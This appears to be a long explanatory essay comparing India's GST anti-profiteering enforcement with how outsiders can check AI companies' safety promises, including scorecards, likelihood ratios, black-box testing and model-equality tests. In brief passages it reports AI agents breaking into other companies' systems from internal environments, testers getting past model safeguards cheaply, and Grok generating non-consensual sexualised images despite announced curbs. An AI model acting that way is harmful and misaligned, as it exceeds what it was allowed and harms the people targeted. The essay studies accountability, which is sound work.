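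In court, Sharma Trading also argued that the old price was justified because the bottle had grown by 100 ml. This defence has some economic merit, because if a bottle grows from 400 to 500 ml at the same price, the price per millilitre falls by 20%, far more than the 7.8% needed for full pass-through. But the lower unit price only helps buyers who wanted a larger bottle, and the 1,288 bottles the distributor already had in stock on the eve of the tax cut can't have been enlarged in response to it.

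The judges rejected the argument. They followed their court's earlier ruling that a seller must pass on a tax cut as a lower price and may not substitute extra volume or free goods. They added that a company restricts the consumer's choice when it enlarges a product without being asked and charges the same price, and called this "nothing but deception". They rejected the offer of a free bar of Dove soap with the Vaseline for the same reason.

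The case ended on 23 September 2025, nearly eight years after the sales. The court upheld the order and sent the 555,126 rupees that the distributor had deposited during the case to the Consumer Welfare Fund. It imposed no penalty because the Authority had dropped penalty proceedings over conduct that predated January 2020, when a specific penalty of 10% of the profiteered amount was added to the act. The customer who complained was due 184 rupees plus interest for 11 bottles bought on 28 November 2017.

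The Authority itself had been less strict about larger packs in December 2018, when it ruled on Hindustan Unilever's own prices less than four months after its order against the distributor. BloombergQuint's *GST Anti-Profiteering Body Rules HUL Made Unjust Profit Of Rs 535 Crore* gives the Authority's figure as 5.35 billion rupees and the company's as 1.6 billion. The Authority then made deductions that brought the sum down to 3.83 billion, including 687 million for larger packs, according to IBTimes India. It called this concession an exception, DNA reported, and refused the same argument in later cases. A manufacturer that had chosen larger packs in good faith could not have known in advance whether the Authority would count them as passing on the tax cut.

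### How the Authority calculated profiteering

For companies that sold at many different prices, the Authority needed a more complicated method than it had used for the Vaseline. *GST Anti-Profiteering* (2021), an article by two members of the Indian law firm ELP, criticises that method in detail. ELP represented consumer goods and property companies against the Authority, and one of the two appeared for Sharma Trading, according to the list of counsel in the Delhi High Court's *Lifestyle International Pvt. Ltd. versus Union of India & Ors*. That is a reason to check the firm's account of what the Authority did, but anyone can test the article's objections with simple arithmetic.

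According to ELP, the Authority often proceeded as follows for consumer goods:

1. It calculated a product's average base price before the tax cut, in most cases a single average for all of India.
2. It compared the base price of each later sale with that average.
3. If the later price was higher, it counted the difference as profiteering and added the GST on that difference.
4. If the later price was lower, it counted nothing.

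Abraham and Machchhar (2025), in *GST rate rationalization*, also describe comparing an earlier average price with the price of each later sale, but mention separate averages for different categories of customer. Their firm also acted for companies, so neither account is neutral.

To see what goes wrong, suppose a seller charges different base prices in three towns, perhaps because transport costs differ, and leaves all three unchanged when the tax falls.

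| Town | Base price before | Base price after | Difference from the average of 100 | Counted as profiteering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 90 | −10 | 0 |
| B | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 110 | 110 | +10 | 10 |
| Total | | | 0 | 10 |

Every buyer has received the whole tax cut, since base prices are unchanged and the tax on them is lower. Yet the method gives a figure of 10 rupees of profiteering, or 11.80 with GST. Subtracting the amounts below the average from the amounts above it (netting off) would give the correct answer of zero.

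In symbols, let pᵢ be the base price of each later sale and p̄ the earlier average. The Authority added up

max(0, pᵢ − p̄)

over all sales, whereas netting off adds up pᵢ − p̄. If prices vary around an unchanged average, the netted total is zero, but the Authority's total is positive and grows with the variation. A company could comply perfectly and still owe a large sum because it sold in many places at different prices.

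The government had a serious reason for refusing to net off. Section 171 refers to "any supply", and the government's lawyers read this as giving every buyer a right to the tax cut, so a discount in one town cannot make up for an overcharge in another. Suppose instead that buyers in all three towns had paid 100 rupees before the cut and then paid 90, 100 and 110. The buyer in town C really would have lost 10 rupees, and netting off would have hidden that loss.

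But protecting each buyer requires comparing each price with what the same buyer, or at least buyers in the same town, paid before the tax cut. The Authority instead compared individual prices with a national average, which produces the false finding. The Vaseline case did not have this problem, because the invoices showed the same customer paying the same distributor before and after the cut.

ELP also complains that the Authority disregarded rising costs. As with Australian fuel, rising costs can hide a tax cut that a seller has passed on in full. Suppose a product's ingredients cost 5 rupees more just as GST falls from 28% to 18%, and the seller raises the base price from 100 rupees to 105. The Authority's method treats the extra 5 rupees as profiteering, even though the customer pays 10.50 rupees less than they would have without the tax cut.

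ELP overstates this complaint when it says the Authority completely discarded costs. Abraham and Machchhar report that it sometimes took them into account, when a company had evidence of similar increases in the past. But according to the National Anti-Profiteering Authority's *Director General of Anti-Profiteering vs M/s Procter & Gamble Home Products*, investigators refused to allow for the cost of longer promotions because they considered these the company's own business decision. They also rejected an argument based on smaller government refunds for factories in poorer regions. Companies could not predict which costs the Authority would accept. The act also set no date after which companies could set prices freely, so the longer an investigation ran, the more time other costs had to change.

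### The method for flats

The calculation for property developers was worse. GST gave developers credits for taxes on building materials that they previously had to absorb, and Section 171 required them to pass this saving on to buyers. The Authority divided a developer's tax credits by its turnover for the periods before and after GST began, and treated the increase in the ratio as the saving. But turnover depends on when buyers pay, which has little to do with when the developer buys the materials that earn the credits.

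The companies gave the Delhi High Court an example of two developers with identical projects of 100 flats at 10 million rupees each. Developer A collected 60% of the money before GST and Developer B only 20%. By the Authority's method, A owed its buyers a benefit of 15% and B owed nothing. Invented credits of 18 million rupees before GST and 72 million after it, the same for both developers, reproduce that result:

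- Developer A: 72/400 − 18/600 = 18% − 3% = 15%
- Developer B: 72/800 − 18/200 = 9% − 9% = 0%

The same approach gave strange results for real buyers in a luxury development by the company DLF, where investigators calculated benefits ranging from 11,328 to 230,148 rupees for flats of the same size. DLF had divided its total saving by floor area and given each of those buyers 488,500 rupees.

### The Delhi High Court's answer

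On 29 January 2024, the court upheld Section 171 and the rules made under it, in a judgment reproduced in TaxGuru's *Reckitt Benckiser India Private Limited Vs Union of India & Ors*. The judges reasoned that governments had given up tax revenue for the benefit of consumers, and that sellers had no right to keep it. They also held that no single formula could fit every industry, so the Authority could choose a method case by case as long as it was fair and reasonable. If the Authority had treated similar companies differently, they held, the remedy was to set aside the wrong orders one at a time and leave the law in place.

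The court sided with the companies on some important points. It agreed that the method for flats was flawed and endorsed dividing each project's total saving by its floor area, as DLF had done. It also accepted that a seller could justify a higher price by proving that its costs had risen, provided this was not a pretext. An unchanged price is therefore presumed to be profiteering unless the seller proves otherwise. But the court agreed with the government that the seller owes the tax cut to each buyer on each product, and it ruled out offering larger packs, free goods or festival discounts instead.

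The court was right that soap and flats need different calculations, but that doesn't explain why the Authority could not publish a method for each. The companies pointed out that in 1999, before Australia introduced its GST, the ACCC had issued detailed guidelines on how it would treat costs and when a business could average across products. The judges dismissed the comparison because the Australian law regulated prices and Section 171 dealt only with tax. That difference may matter for constitutional law, but both regulators had to estimate what a seller would have charged without the tax change.

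Setting orders aside one by one was also very slow. *Anti Profiteering*, from India's institute of cost accountants (ICMAI), says that High Courts suspended many of the Authority's orders, mostly because the Authority had no method for computing the benefit. In August 2025, 98 petitions were still on the Delhi High Court's list, and the lawyers were debating whether to send them back to a new tribunal. By then, some companies had taken their challenge against the law itself to the Supreme Court.

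By then the Authority no longer existed. In November 2022 the government gave its work to the Competition Commission of India, and in September 2024 it moved the work to the tribunal that hears GST appeals. It also barred new complaints from 1 April 2025, although older cases would continue. Business Standard's *GSTAT filings cross 75,000, but only 83 cases disposed of so far* (2026) reported that the tribunal had received 75,155 cases of all kinds by August 2026.

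### Watching prices without a complaints body

India made another large round of GST cuts on 22 September 2025, reducing its four main rates to two, 5% and 18%. Customers soon complained on social media that some companies had not lowered their prices, but no official body accepted anti-profiteering complaints any longer.

The government monitored prices instead. In a letter of 9 September, the finance ministry told field officers to report every month for six months on 54 everyday items, including butter, shampoo, televisions and cement (Informist, *GST Rejig*, 2025). Officers were to record each item's brand and its maximum retail price before and after the cut. Senior officials would decide what to do if many companies kept the tax savings instead of lowering prices.

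A fixed list of products and a known date made this more orderly than waiting for complaints. But the ministry sent the letter six days after announcing the cuts, so a seller could have raised its price before an officer recorded it. A maximum retail price is also only a ceiling, so shops may charge less.

Officials nevertheless soon drew an encouraging conclusion. The News Minute's *Govt tracks GST rate cut benefits, field reports due by September end* reported that preliminary monitoring found lower prices in almost 90% of sectors. That figure does not show how much of the tax saving sellers passed on, because a sector could count whether its prices fell by a tenth of the saving or by all of it. The figure also came from a government that wanted its reform to succeed, before the first field reports were due.

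### Four lessons for judging a promise from outside

India's clearest mistake was to apply an unpublished test. A published test lets companies comply and critics find errors, such as comparing individual prices with a national average, before anyone has to pay. Publishing a test also makes it easier to game, but honest companies can fail a secret test without knowing what they did wrong. Researchers who score AI companies on their safety promises should publish their criteria before they look at the results.

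They should also count evidence that a company kept its commitments, not only evidence that it broke them. Someone who records every late system card and ignores those that appeared on time will eventually find fault with any company that releases enough models. If the promise covers every model, one late card is still a breach, just as one overcharged buyer was under Section 171. But the critic then has to show that this particular card was late, not infer it from an average.

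Allowing for other causes is harder without legal powers. The Delhi High Court presumed a breach when the price had not fallen and let the seller prove otherwise. This is sensible when a regulator can demand invoices and cost records. A journalist who finds that an AI company has published less than it promised can ask for an explanation but usually can't check the answer, so the presumption of a breach should be weaker.

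The larger Vaseline bottle shows why it is worth deciding early which substitutes count. An AI company that promised testing by outside experts might instead run more extensive tests with its own staff and argue that the public is just as safe. That could be true, but the public would have only the company's own account instead of evidence from outsiders, so a promise that allowed this substitution would be much harder to check.

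## Which AI safety promises can be checked from outside the company?

Outsiders can usually check a promise to publish something. They can partly check a promise about how a product behaves, but barely check a promise about what staff do inside the company. Public scorecards grade companies on all three kinds of promise, and most of the evidence behind the grades is material the companies chose to publish.

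### A scorecard for the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues scored the sixteen signatories of the 2023 White House commitments on evidence available up to 31 December 2024. They used 30 yes-or-no questions based on passages from the commitments, such as whether the company has a programme for detecting insider threats. Two of the researchers separately answered every question for every company, giving a source and a quotation for each answer, and the whole team then settled the disagreements.

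The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. No company satisfied all 30 questions, and the averages for the eight commitments were far apart:

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marks of origin for audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
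| Research on societal risks | 55% |
| Information sharing | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Outside reporting of vulnerabilities | 34% |
| Protection of model weights | 17% or 23% |

The last row has two figures because the paper gives 17% in its abstract and 23% in its tables. The whole difference comes from Palantir, which scores zero in the text and full marks in the tables. With only sixteen companies, three answers about one of them move the average by six percentage points.

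Since the researchers counted only what companies published about themselves, a score of zero doesn't prove that a company broke a commitment. A company could keep every commitment except the one on public reporting and still score zero. The researchers thought relying on company disclosures was fairer because companies control what they publish, but not what is leaked or reported in the press. They also thought it was reasonable to judge companies on their disclosures, since the companies had made prominent public promises and spoken in favour of transparency. These are good reasons to rank companies by openness, but the ranking doesn't measure compliance.

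High scores also need careful interpretation. The 92% for marks of origin includes companies that make no audio or image models and so received the points automatically. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84%. The researchers also gave credit for a helpful step even when the company did something else that worked against it. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Counting only the helpful steps biases the total, as does the opposite choice made by India's anti-profiteering authority, which counted prices above the average and ignored those below it.

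The two scorers initially agreed on 76% of the 480 answers, though they would have agreed on about half by guessing at random. The researchers blame much of the disagreement on vague wording, such as the promise to "empower" trust and safety teams. They published every score with its justification, so anyone who disagrees with a score can recalculate the result. Companies could not do this with the Indian authority's method because it was unpublished.

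### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies using expert judgement instead of a fixed points system. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June for the Summer 2026 edition. It sorted the evidence into 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment and governance. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the domains they knew, weighing the indicators as they saw fit. The institute converted the grades to a scale from 0 for an F to 4 for an A, averaged them within each domain, and then averaged the six domain scores.

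| Company | Grade | Points | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | No |

The five companies that answered the survey ranked in the top five. Companies that care about safety may be more willing to answer. But answering also gives the experts more information they can give credit for, and it is itself one of the indicators, so a company's grade depends partly on whether it cooperates with the institute.

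Three kinds of evidence in the index come from outside the companies. Four indicators use independent benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions that outsiders put to the models. News reports supply much of the record on safety incidents and military use. Independent organisations contributed analyses, for instance of the companies' safety frameworks and whistleblowing policies. The rest of the evidence is mostly system cards, company policies and survey answers. The benchmark indicators are four of the nine in one of six domains, so they would have determined only about 7% of the overall grade if the experts had weighted indicators equally.

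The institute says it has to assume official reports are truthful, and calls this a significant limitation. It does not grade how well companies protect their model weights, because they rarely disclose enough. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of the experts are prominent critics with serious concerns about advanced AI, which may make the grades harsher. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that let anyone download their models. That objection is partly fair for indicators about safeguards, because users who download a model can remove its safeguards. But it doesn't explain why Mistral, which signed the Seoul commitments, had published no safety framework two years later.

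Scores based on disclosure can also change for reasons unrelated to safety. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which grades companies on how much they reveal about their models, reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Companies that prepared their own transparency reports and worked closely with the index's researchers scored considerably higher than the rest. A company could therefore lose many points by assigning fewer people to this work, even if it tested its models exactly as before.

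### Is the promise definite enough to check?

Sometimes the promise itself makes checking difficult. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Low scores are not surprising, because those industries have had decades to develop their practices. But a company could have scored 54% by combining the best practices already in the twelve frameworks.

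The commitments in companies' safety frameworks are often too vague for outsiders to determine whether a company has kept them. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. An outsider with a complete record of a company's tests might still not know whether a risk had become "severe" in the company's sense. A company could fix this by naming in advance a test and the score that would count as "severe".

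### Eight promises and the traces they leave

Once a promise is definite, the next question is what outsiders would see if the company broke it, and what else could produce the same sign. The table covers both for eight common promises. The ratings are judgements and could change with the wording of a particular promise.

| Promise | Expected outside sign of a breach | Other causes of the same sign | Strength of inference |
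|---|---|---|---|
| Publish test results | No system card with a new model, or one without the promised results | The promise covers only the most powerful models, or the release is a minor update | Strong on publication, weak on the quality of the tests |
| Mark generated content | New images or audio from the product carry no detectable mark | Editing removed the mark, or the public has no tool that can read it | Strong if the tester generated the file, weak if the tester found it online |
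| Resist misuse | Testers obtain help that the company promised to block | The help adds nothing to a web search, or the company promised only reasonable safeguards | Moderate |
| Pay bug bounties | No programme, or rules that exclude the promised problems | The company runs a private programme | Strong on public rules, weak on what the company does with reports |
| Protect model weights | Stolen weights appear, or a theft becomes public | An exceptionally capable attacker beat good security | Almost none before a failure, moderate after one |
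| Share information with governments | No agreement, and no agency mentions receiving anything | Both sides keep the exchange confidential | Weak |
| Limit internal use | A model causes harm outside the company | A rare accident got past good controls | Almost none before a failure, moderate after one |
| Pause if risks are too high | A release follows test results above the company's threshold | The company judged its safeguards sufficient | Weak unless the threshold and the safeguards are specific |

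A promise to publish a document is the easiest to check because anyone outside the company can see whether the document has been published. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of the twenty companies that had by then signed the Seoul commitments had not published the framework they promised. The document's contents are much harder to verify. Every company that Wang and colleagues studied scored a point for reporting its models' capabilities, but companies also have a commercial reason to report these, so the point is poor evidence that the promise made any difference.

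Outsiders can check a promise to mark AI-generated content well because they can generate a new image and look for the mark. The White House commitment covers only audio and visual content, so unmarked text doesn't break it. It also covers only systems introduced after the company has developed its marking method. This leaves out older products, and a company that never finishes the method could argue that it doesn't have to mark anything yet. Some marks are also hard for outsiders to detect. The Future of Life Institute found that Google embeds a pattern called SynthID in images and text but limited its online detector to approved journalists, media professionals and researchers. OpenAI attached information about an image's origin to the file, but that information can be removed. If a picture has passed through several websites, a missing label is therefore little evidence that the company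 failed to add one.

Chinese law requires labels on AI-generated content, so a label on an image from a Chinese product may show only that the company obeyed the law. The label is weak evidence that the company would keep a voluntary promise.

Outside testers can check a model's resistance to misuse by trying to get past its safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research group FAR.AI, reported that under identical test conditions, testers got past the safeguards of two of four leading models for under $300 each, while the other two models' safeguards held. These results are good evidence about the safeguards, but they prove that a company broke a promise only if it had promised that its safeguards would withstand that kind of attack.

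A bug bounty's public rules show which problems a company will pay outsiders to find. A year after the first White House commitments, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that the programmes of Google, Microsoft and Meta technically met the commitment but excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. By June 2026, Anthropic offered up to $35,000 for a new jailbreak that worked across many questions, and OpenAI had a $25,000 prize for one that got past its safeguards on five biology questions. Both programmes bound participants to secrecy about their findings, so outsiders can confirm that the prizes exist, but not how many people won them or whether the companies fixed the problems participants found.

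### Promises that leave almost no trace until they fail

Outsiders have almost no evidence of whether a company is keeping its promises to secure model weights and limit internal use until those protections fail. Strong and weak security look the same from outside until someone steals the weights, and a thief who plans to use them quietly has good reason to hide the theft.

Even a visible incident can be hard to interpret. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, reported that OpenAI had discovered an alleged spy, whom the FBI then arrested. The report does not establish that anyone took model weights. If the allegation is true, OpenAI's security failed to keep a spy out, but the company also caught the spy, which it might never have done without a way to detect insiders. Wang and colleagues had given OpenAI a zero for its insider threat programme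 because they found no published evidence of one at the end of 2024. The arrest is some evidence that OpenAI could catch insiders by October 2026, but it doesn't show whether the company could do so two years earlier.

A company can use a powerful model internally for months before the public learns that it exists. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in a survey that outside safety testing of GPT-5.5 finished only after broad internal use had begun, while Meta said that testing of its Muse Spark model finished before broad internal use. Outsiders know the order of events only because the institute asked and the companies answered. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how, in 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other companies from supposedly secure internal environments. The victims could notice those break-ins,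 but if a model had done the same thing on its developer's own network, outsiders would probably have heard nothing unless the developer told them. The internal controls in the White House accord of September 2026 are hard to check from outside for the same reason.

A company can break a promise to share information with governments without leaving any public evidence. Every company in the study by Wang and colleagues got a point for joining a forum, because all of them belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with a government, because they had agreements that gave the institute direct access to their models. Meta said it had met this commitment by publishing material about its models, but the researchers rejected this because anyone could read that material. They were looking for information sharing that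 the public could not see, so they had to rely on the announcement of an agreement.

Public silence is weak evidence that a company failed to share promised test results with a government, because the government may also want to keep them private. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that the American and British testing bodies sometimes prefer not to publish their full findings. But the agency receiving the results is outside the company, and it could confirm that it had received them without revealing what they were. A short statement to that effect would be much better evidence than the company's own assurance.

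Pausing is the most consequential of the eight promises and among the hardest to check. A company might keep it by abandoning a training run that outsiders never knew about. A long gap between releases doesn't prove that a company paused for safety, because it might have run short of computing power or been disappointed with the model. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a release broke the promise, since the company decides whether the model crossed the threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks attach phrases such as "may consider" to major steps like pausing, and that it is unclear who makes the final decision.

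Outsiders can at least see when a company changes its promise. The Future of Life Institute's expert panel concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally. Some of the new versions depend on what competitors do. To show that a company had broken one of these, an outsider would have to establish both how dangerous its model was and what its rivals had done about their own models.

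### Weighing a sign with the likelihood ratio

A sign matters only to the extent that it is more common when companies break a promise than when they keep it, which is what the likelihood ratio measures. The rule for updating a belief is

odds of a breach after the sign = odds before × likelihood ratio

where the odds are the chance of a breach divided by the chance that there was none.

Suppose the chance of a breach is 20% before anyone looks, and a certain sign appears in 60% of breaches and 10% of kept promises. The odds of a breach start at 20/80, or 0.25. Seeing the sign multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio of 60/10, or 6. The new odds are 1.5, which is a 60% chance of a breach.

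Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 100 promises, companies break 20 and keep 80. The sign appears in 12 of the broken promises and 8 of the kept ones, so 12 of the 20 promises with the sign are broken. Of the 80 promises without the sign, 8 are broken, so the chance of a breach falls to 10% when the sign is absent.

In this example, the chance of a breach depends heavily on how often the sign appears when a promise has been kept. If it appeared in 30% of kept promises instead of 10%, the chance of a breach would be 33% instead of 60%. If it appeared in 2%, the chance would be 88%. A sign that appeared in 90% of breaches instead of 60% would raise the chance only from 60% to 69%. An investigator who has found a suspicious sign should therefore spend time on the innocent explanations in the table's third column, because ruling one out can raise the estimated chance of a breach more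 than finding a sign that appears in more breaches.

The same arithmetic explains why the absence of a known theft is such weak evidence about weight security. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 95% of companies with poor security go a year without a publicly known theft, compared with 99% of those with good security. The ratio for a year without a known theft is then 95/99, or about 0.96, which lowers a 20% probability of poor security to just over 19%.

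Two signs can be combined by multiplying their ratios, but only if they are independent given whether the company kept its promise. A second independent sign with a ratio of 6 would raise the 60% to 90%. Two newspaper stories based on the same leaked email are not independent, so they should count as roughly one sign.

Searching through many releases creates a subtler problem. Suppose that a company has released ten models, and that there is a 20% chance that it broke its promise for exactly one of them. A researcher checks all ten for the same sign as before and finds it once. That one sign multiplies the odds of a breach for that model by 6. But each of the nine clean results is evidence against a breach, with a ratio of 40/90, or 0.44. Since the breach could equally well have been in any of the ten, the overall ratio is the average:

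(6 + 9 × 0.44) / 10 = 1

The chance that the company broke its promise is still 20%. A company that kept every promise would produce, on average, one false alarm for every ten models. A researcher who reported the suspicious model but not the nine clean ones would make the chance of a breach look like 60%.

The figures in these examples are invented because nobody has enough proven cases of broken and kept promises to estimate real ones. For most AI promises, the ratio is a judgement, and people who trust the company will choose a lower one than people who don't. Writing down the two probabilities still helps because it shows where they disagree. The ratio is very high when a document the company promised to publish is missing, since it would almost never be missing if the company had kept its promise. If the company promised to share information confidentially with a government, public silence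 has a ratio near 1, because outsiders would be about as likely to hear nothing whether or not the company kept its promise.

### How far does the comparison with prices hold?

Prices gave regulators a common unit. A tax cut of 10 cents and a price cut of 7 can be compared directly, and so can two petrol stations. AI safety has no such unit. The four benchmark collections in the Future of Life Institute's index put three different companies first:

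| Benchmark | Anthropic | OpenAI | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety (higher is better) | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.81 | **0.98** |
| AIR-Bench (higher is better) | 0.86 | 0.93 | **0.94** | 0.86 |
| TrustLLM (higher is better) | **0.62** | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Center for AI Safety dashboard (lower is better) | **34.8** | 42.3 | 54.5 | 56.3 |

The benchmarks give different results partly because they measure different things. AIR-Bench gives a model thousands of improper requests and records how often it refuses. TrustLLM also covers truthfulness, fairness and privacy, and the dashboard includes tests of whether a model will lie under pressure. Z.ai's model has the best score for refusals, but it got 0.46, the lowest of the eight models tested, on XSTest, a part of HELM Safety that balances helpfulness against harmlessness. It may be refusing many harmless requests too. Nobody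 can say how much refusals should count relative to lies, so any overall safety score depends on weights that someone has chosen.

Even one column of safety scores can mislead, because a mistaken score can be hard to recognise. The index lists Google's Gemini with an accuracy of 0.00 on a HELM Safety test of social bias, but an overall HELM Safety score of 0.87. The overall score averages only the other four tests, so the zero probably reflects a failed measurement. Including it would have lowered Gemini's average to about 0.70.

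Outsiders also rarely know what a company was doing before it made its commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did differently because of their commitments, since public evidence seldom shows this. Companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69% on average, while those that signed two months later scored 45%. The researchers suspect that the first group's existing practices already fitted the commitments better, but testing this would require scores from before July 2023.

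Many AI safety promises can be checked without knowing what the company would have done if it hadn't made them. A company that promises to publish a system card with every model keeps the promise by publishing one each time, even if it would have done so anyway. By contrast, a seller required to pass on a tax cut complies only if its price is lower than it would have been without the cut, so checking compliance requires an estimate of that higher price. For AI promises, a similar estimate is needed to judge whether the promise changed what the company did. It is also needed to check compliance when the promise itself contains a comparison. For example, a rule may cover models that substantially help someone make a weapon, and the amount of help depends on what that person could have done without the model.

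There are also few companies to compare. Forte's study of Italian fuel prices could compare stations on both sides of a border. The White House study covered sixteen companies and the Future of Life Institute covered nine, and these companies differ in size, products and business models. In the White House study, Wang and colleagues found that the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, averaged 74%, while the other ten signatories averaged 41%. But the members include the largest AI developers, and all six were in the first group to sign. With so few companies, it is impossible to tell how much membership contributed to the higher average.

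AI companies also react to one another, as the French stations did when they cut prices to compete with Italian ones. If one company weakens its pledge to pause and its rivals follow, comparing them with one another won't reveal the change. Comparing each company's promises with its own earlier ones avoids this problem, if someone has kept the old versions. For promises about a model's behaviour, researchers can also ask a company's old and new models the same questions, as long as the company keeps the old one available.

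## What can testing a released model show?

Anyone with an account can send requests to a released model and record its answers. A black-box test uses only these inputs and outputs, without access to the model's weights, code or records. It is the most direct check that outsiders can run without the company's help, and it suits promises about what a product does, such as refusing dangerous requests or marking the images it makes. Outsiders can also test whether a service runs the model it advertises. Website owners can check their server logs to see whether AI companies respect requests not to collect their pages.

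### Testing whether a model refuses

The simplest test is to ask a model for something the company has said it will block. In early 2026, people were using Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women in photographs. Musk's social media company X announced on 14 January that it had "implemented technological measures" to stop Grok editing images of real people in revealing clothing. A week later, *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Euronews, 2026) reported that AI Forensics, a European non-profit, had found Grok could still make sexualised images.

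Nine journalists then ran their own test, described in Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). Grok sometimes produced sexualized images even when they warned it that the person in the picture did not consent. Particle.news' summary of the investigation, *New Tests Find Musk’s Grok Still Generates Non‑Consensual Sexualized Images*, reports that Grok did so for 45 of 55 prompts in the first round and 29 of 43 in the second. It also reports that systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused comparable requests, so blocking them was evidently feasible.

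The curbs X announced covered Grok's public posts, so X did not necessarily break its promise when the private chatbot kept producing such images. But Particle.news also cites the news site MediaNama as finding that Grok's public account was still undressing women in users' photos, which is much harder to reconcile with the announcement. The counts describe results from the reporters' prompts and don't estimate how often Grok fails across all its users.

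A failure rate is also a poor measure of protection against a determined attacker, who can keep trying until something works. FAR.AI's leaderboard is more useful for judging that protection because it measures what it costs to get past a model's safeguards.

### How many clean tests are enough?

A test that finds no failures is harder to interpret. Suppose a model fails on a share p of requests of a certain kind, and a tester sends n independent requests of that kind. The chance that all of them come back clean is

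(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance to 5% and take logarithms:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. A tester who sees no failures in n tests can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

| Claim the tester wants to support | Clean tests needed | Failures per million requests at that rate |
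|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 29 | 100,000 |
| Under 1% | 299 | 10,000 |
| Under 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,000 |
| Under 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | 299,572 | 10 |

A run of 300 tests with no failures supports the claim that a model fails less than 1% of the time, but ruling out a failure rate of one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 such tests. If a popular model received ten million requests of some kind a day and failed on one in 100,000, it would fail 100 times a day, yet a tester who sent 300 of those requests would have a 99.7% chance of seeing no failures.

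The formula assumes that the tests are independent. If a tester writes ten questions and rewords each one 30 times, the 300 results may provide little more information than ten would, and ten tests without a failure only support a limit of 26% on the failure rate. The formula also assumes that the tester recognises every failure. If the person or program grading the answers catches only a share s of the harmful ones, the limit rises to about 3/(s × n). With 300 tests and a grader that catches 80% of failures, the limit is 1.25% instead of 1%.

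Even with perfect grading, a test only shows how the model handles the kinds of request in the sample. A model that answers three hundred short, direct English questions without a failure could still fail often in Swahili, in long conversations or under a newly invented attack. Testers can add such cases, but they can't cover the ones they haven't thought of.

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) proves a general version of this problem for models that become unsafe only in a particular context. If a tester runs m tests, and each has a probability ε of hitting that context, the tester can expect to hit it m × ε times. When that number is small, no black-box method can reliably estimate the model's risk, even if the tester chooses each question based on earlier answers. For example, if each test has a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting the dangerous context, a tester who runs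 10,000 tests still has a 37% chance of never hitting it.

Tests can also make a model look less safe than it is. A team that sends only hostile requests will usually find a much higher failure rate than ordinary users encounter. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), an article on AI tools for lawyers, treats black-box measurements as lower bounds on the true failure rate because the tester can confirm only the failures visible in the output, but that is too strong as a general rule.

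### Is it the model the company described?

A system card describes a particular model, so its tests may not apply if customers are served a different one. Providers have a motive to switch to a smaller model or a quantized copy, which stores the model's numbers less precisely, because both cost less to run. Many customers also use models hosted by other companies, so the company that wrote the system card may not be running the model.

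Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a question of whether two collections of text come from the same source. Their test works as follows:

1. Take about 25 prompts and collect an average of ten answers to each from a trusted copy of the model, and as many from the service.
2. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, count the positions at which both have the same token, a word or piece of a word.
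3. Calculate the distance between the two collections from the average counts: distance = (match within the trusted copy) + (match within the service) − 2 × (match between the two).
4. Repeatedly draw two collections from the trusted copy alone, to see how large the distance gets by chance. Flag the service if its distance is larger than 95% of these.

Suppose, for illustration, that two answers from the same source match at 12 positions on average. If answers from the two different sources also match at 12, the distance is 12 + 12 − 24 = 0. If they match at only 9, the distance is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6.

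In simulations, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning that it detected a typical alteration to a model about three times out of four. The alterations included quantization and a hidden watermark in the text. The test detected nearly every swap between unrelated models, but only about 75% of swaps between closely related models in Meta's Llama family. It was much less likely to detect the mildest loss of numerical precision.

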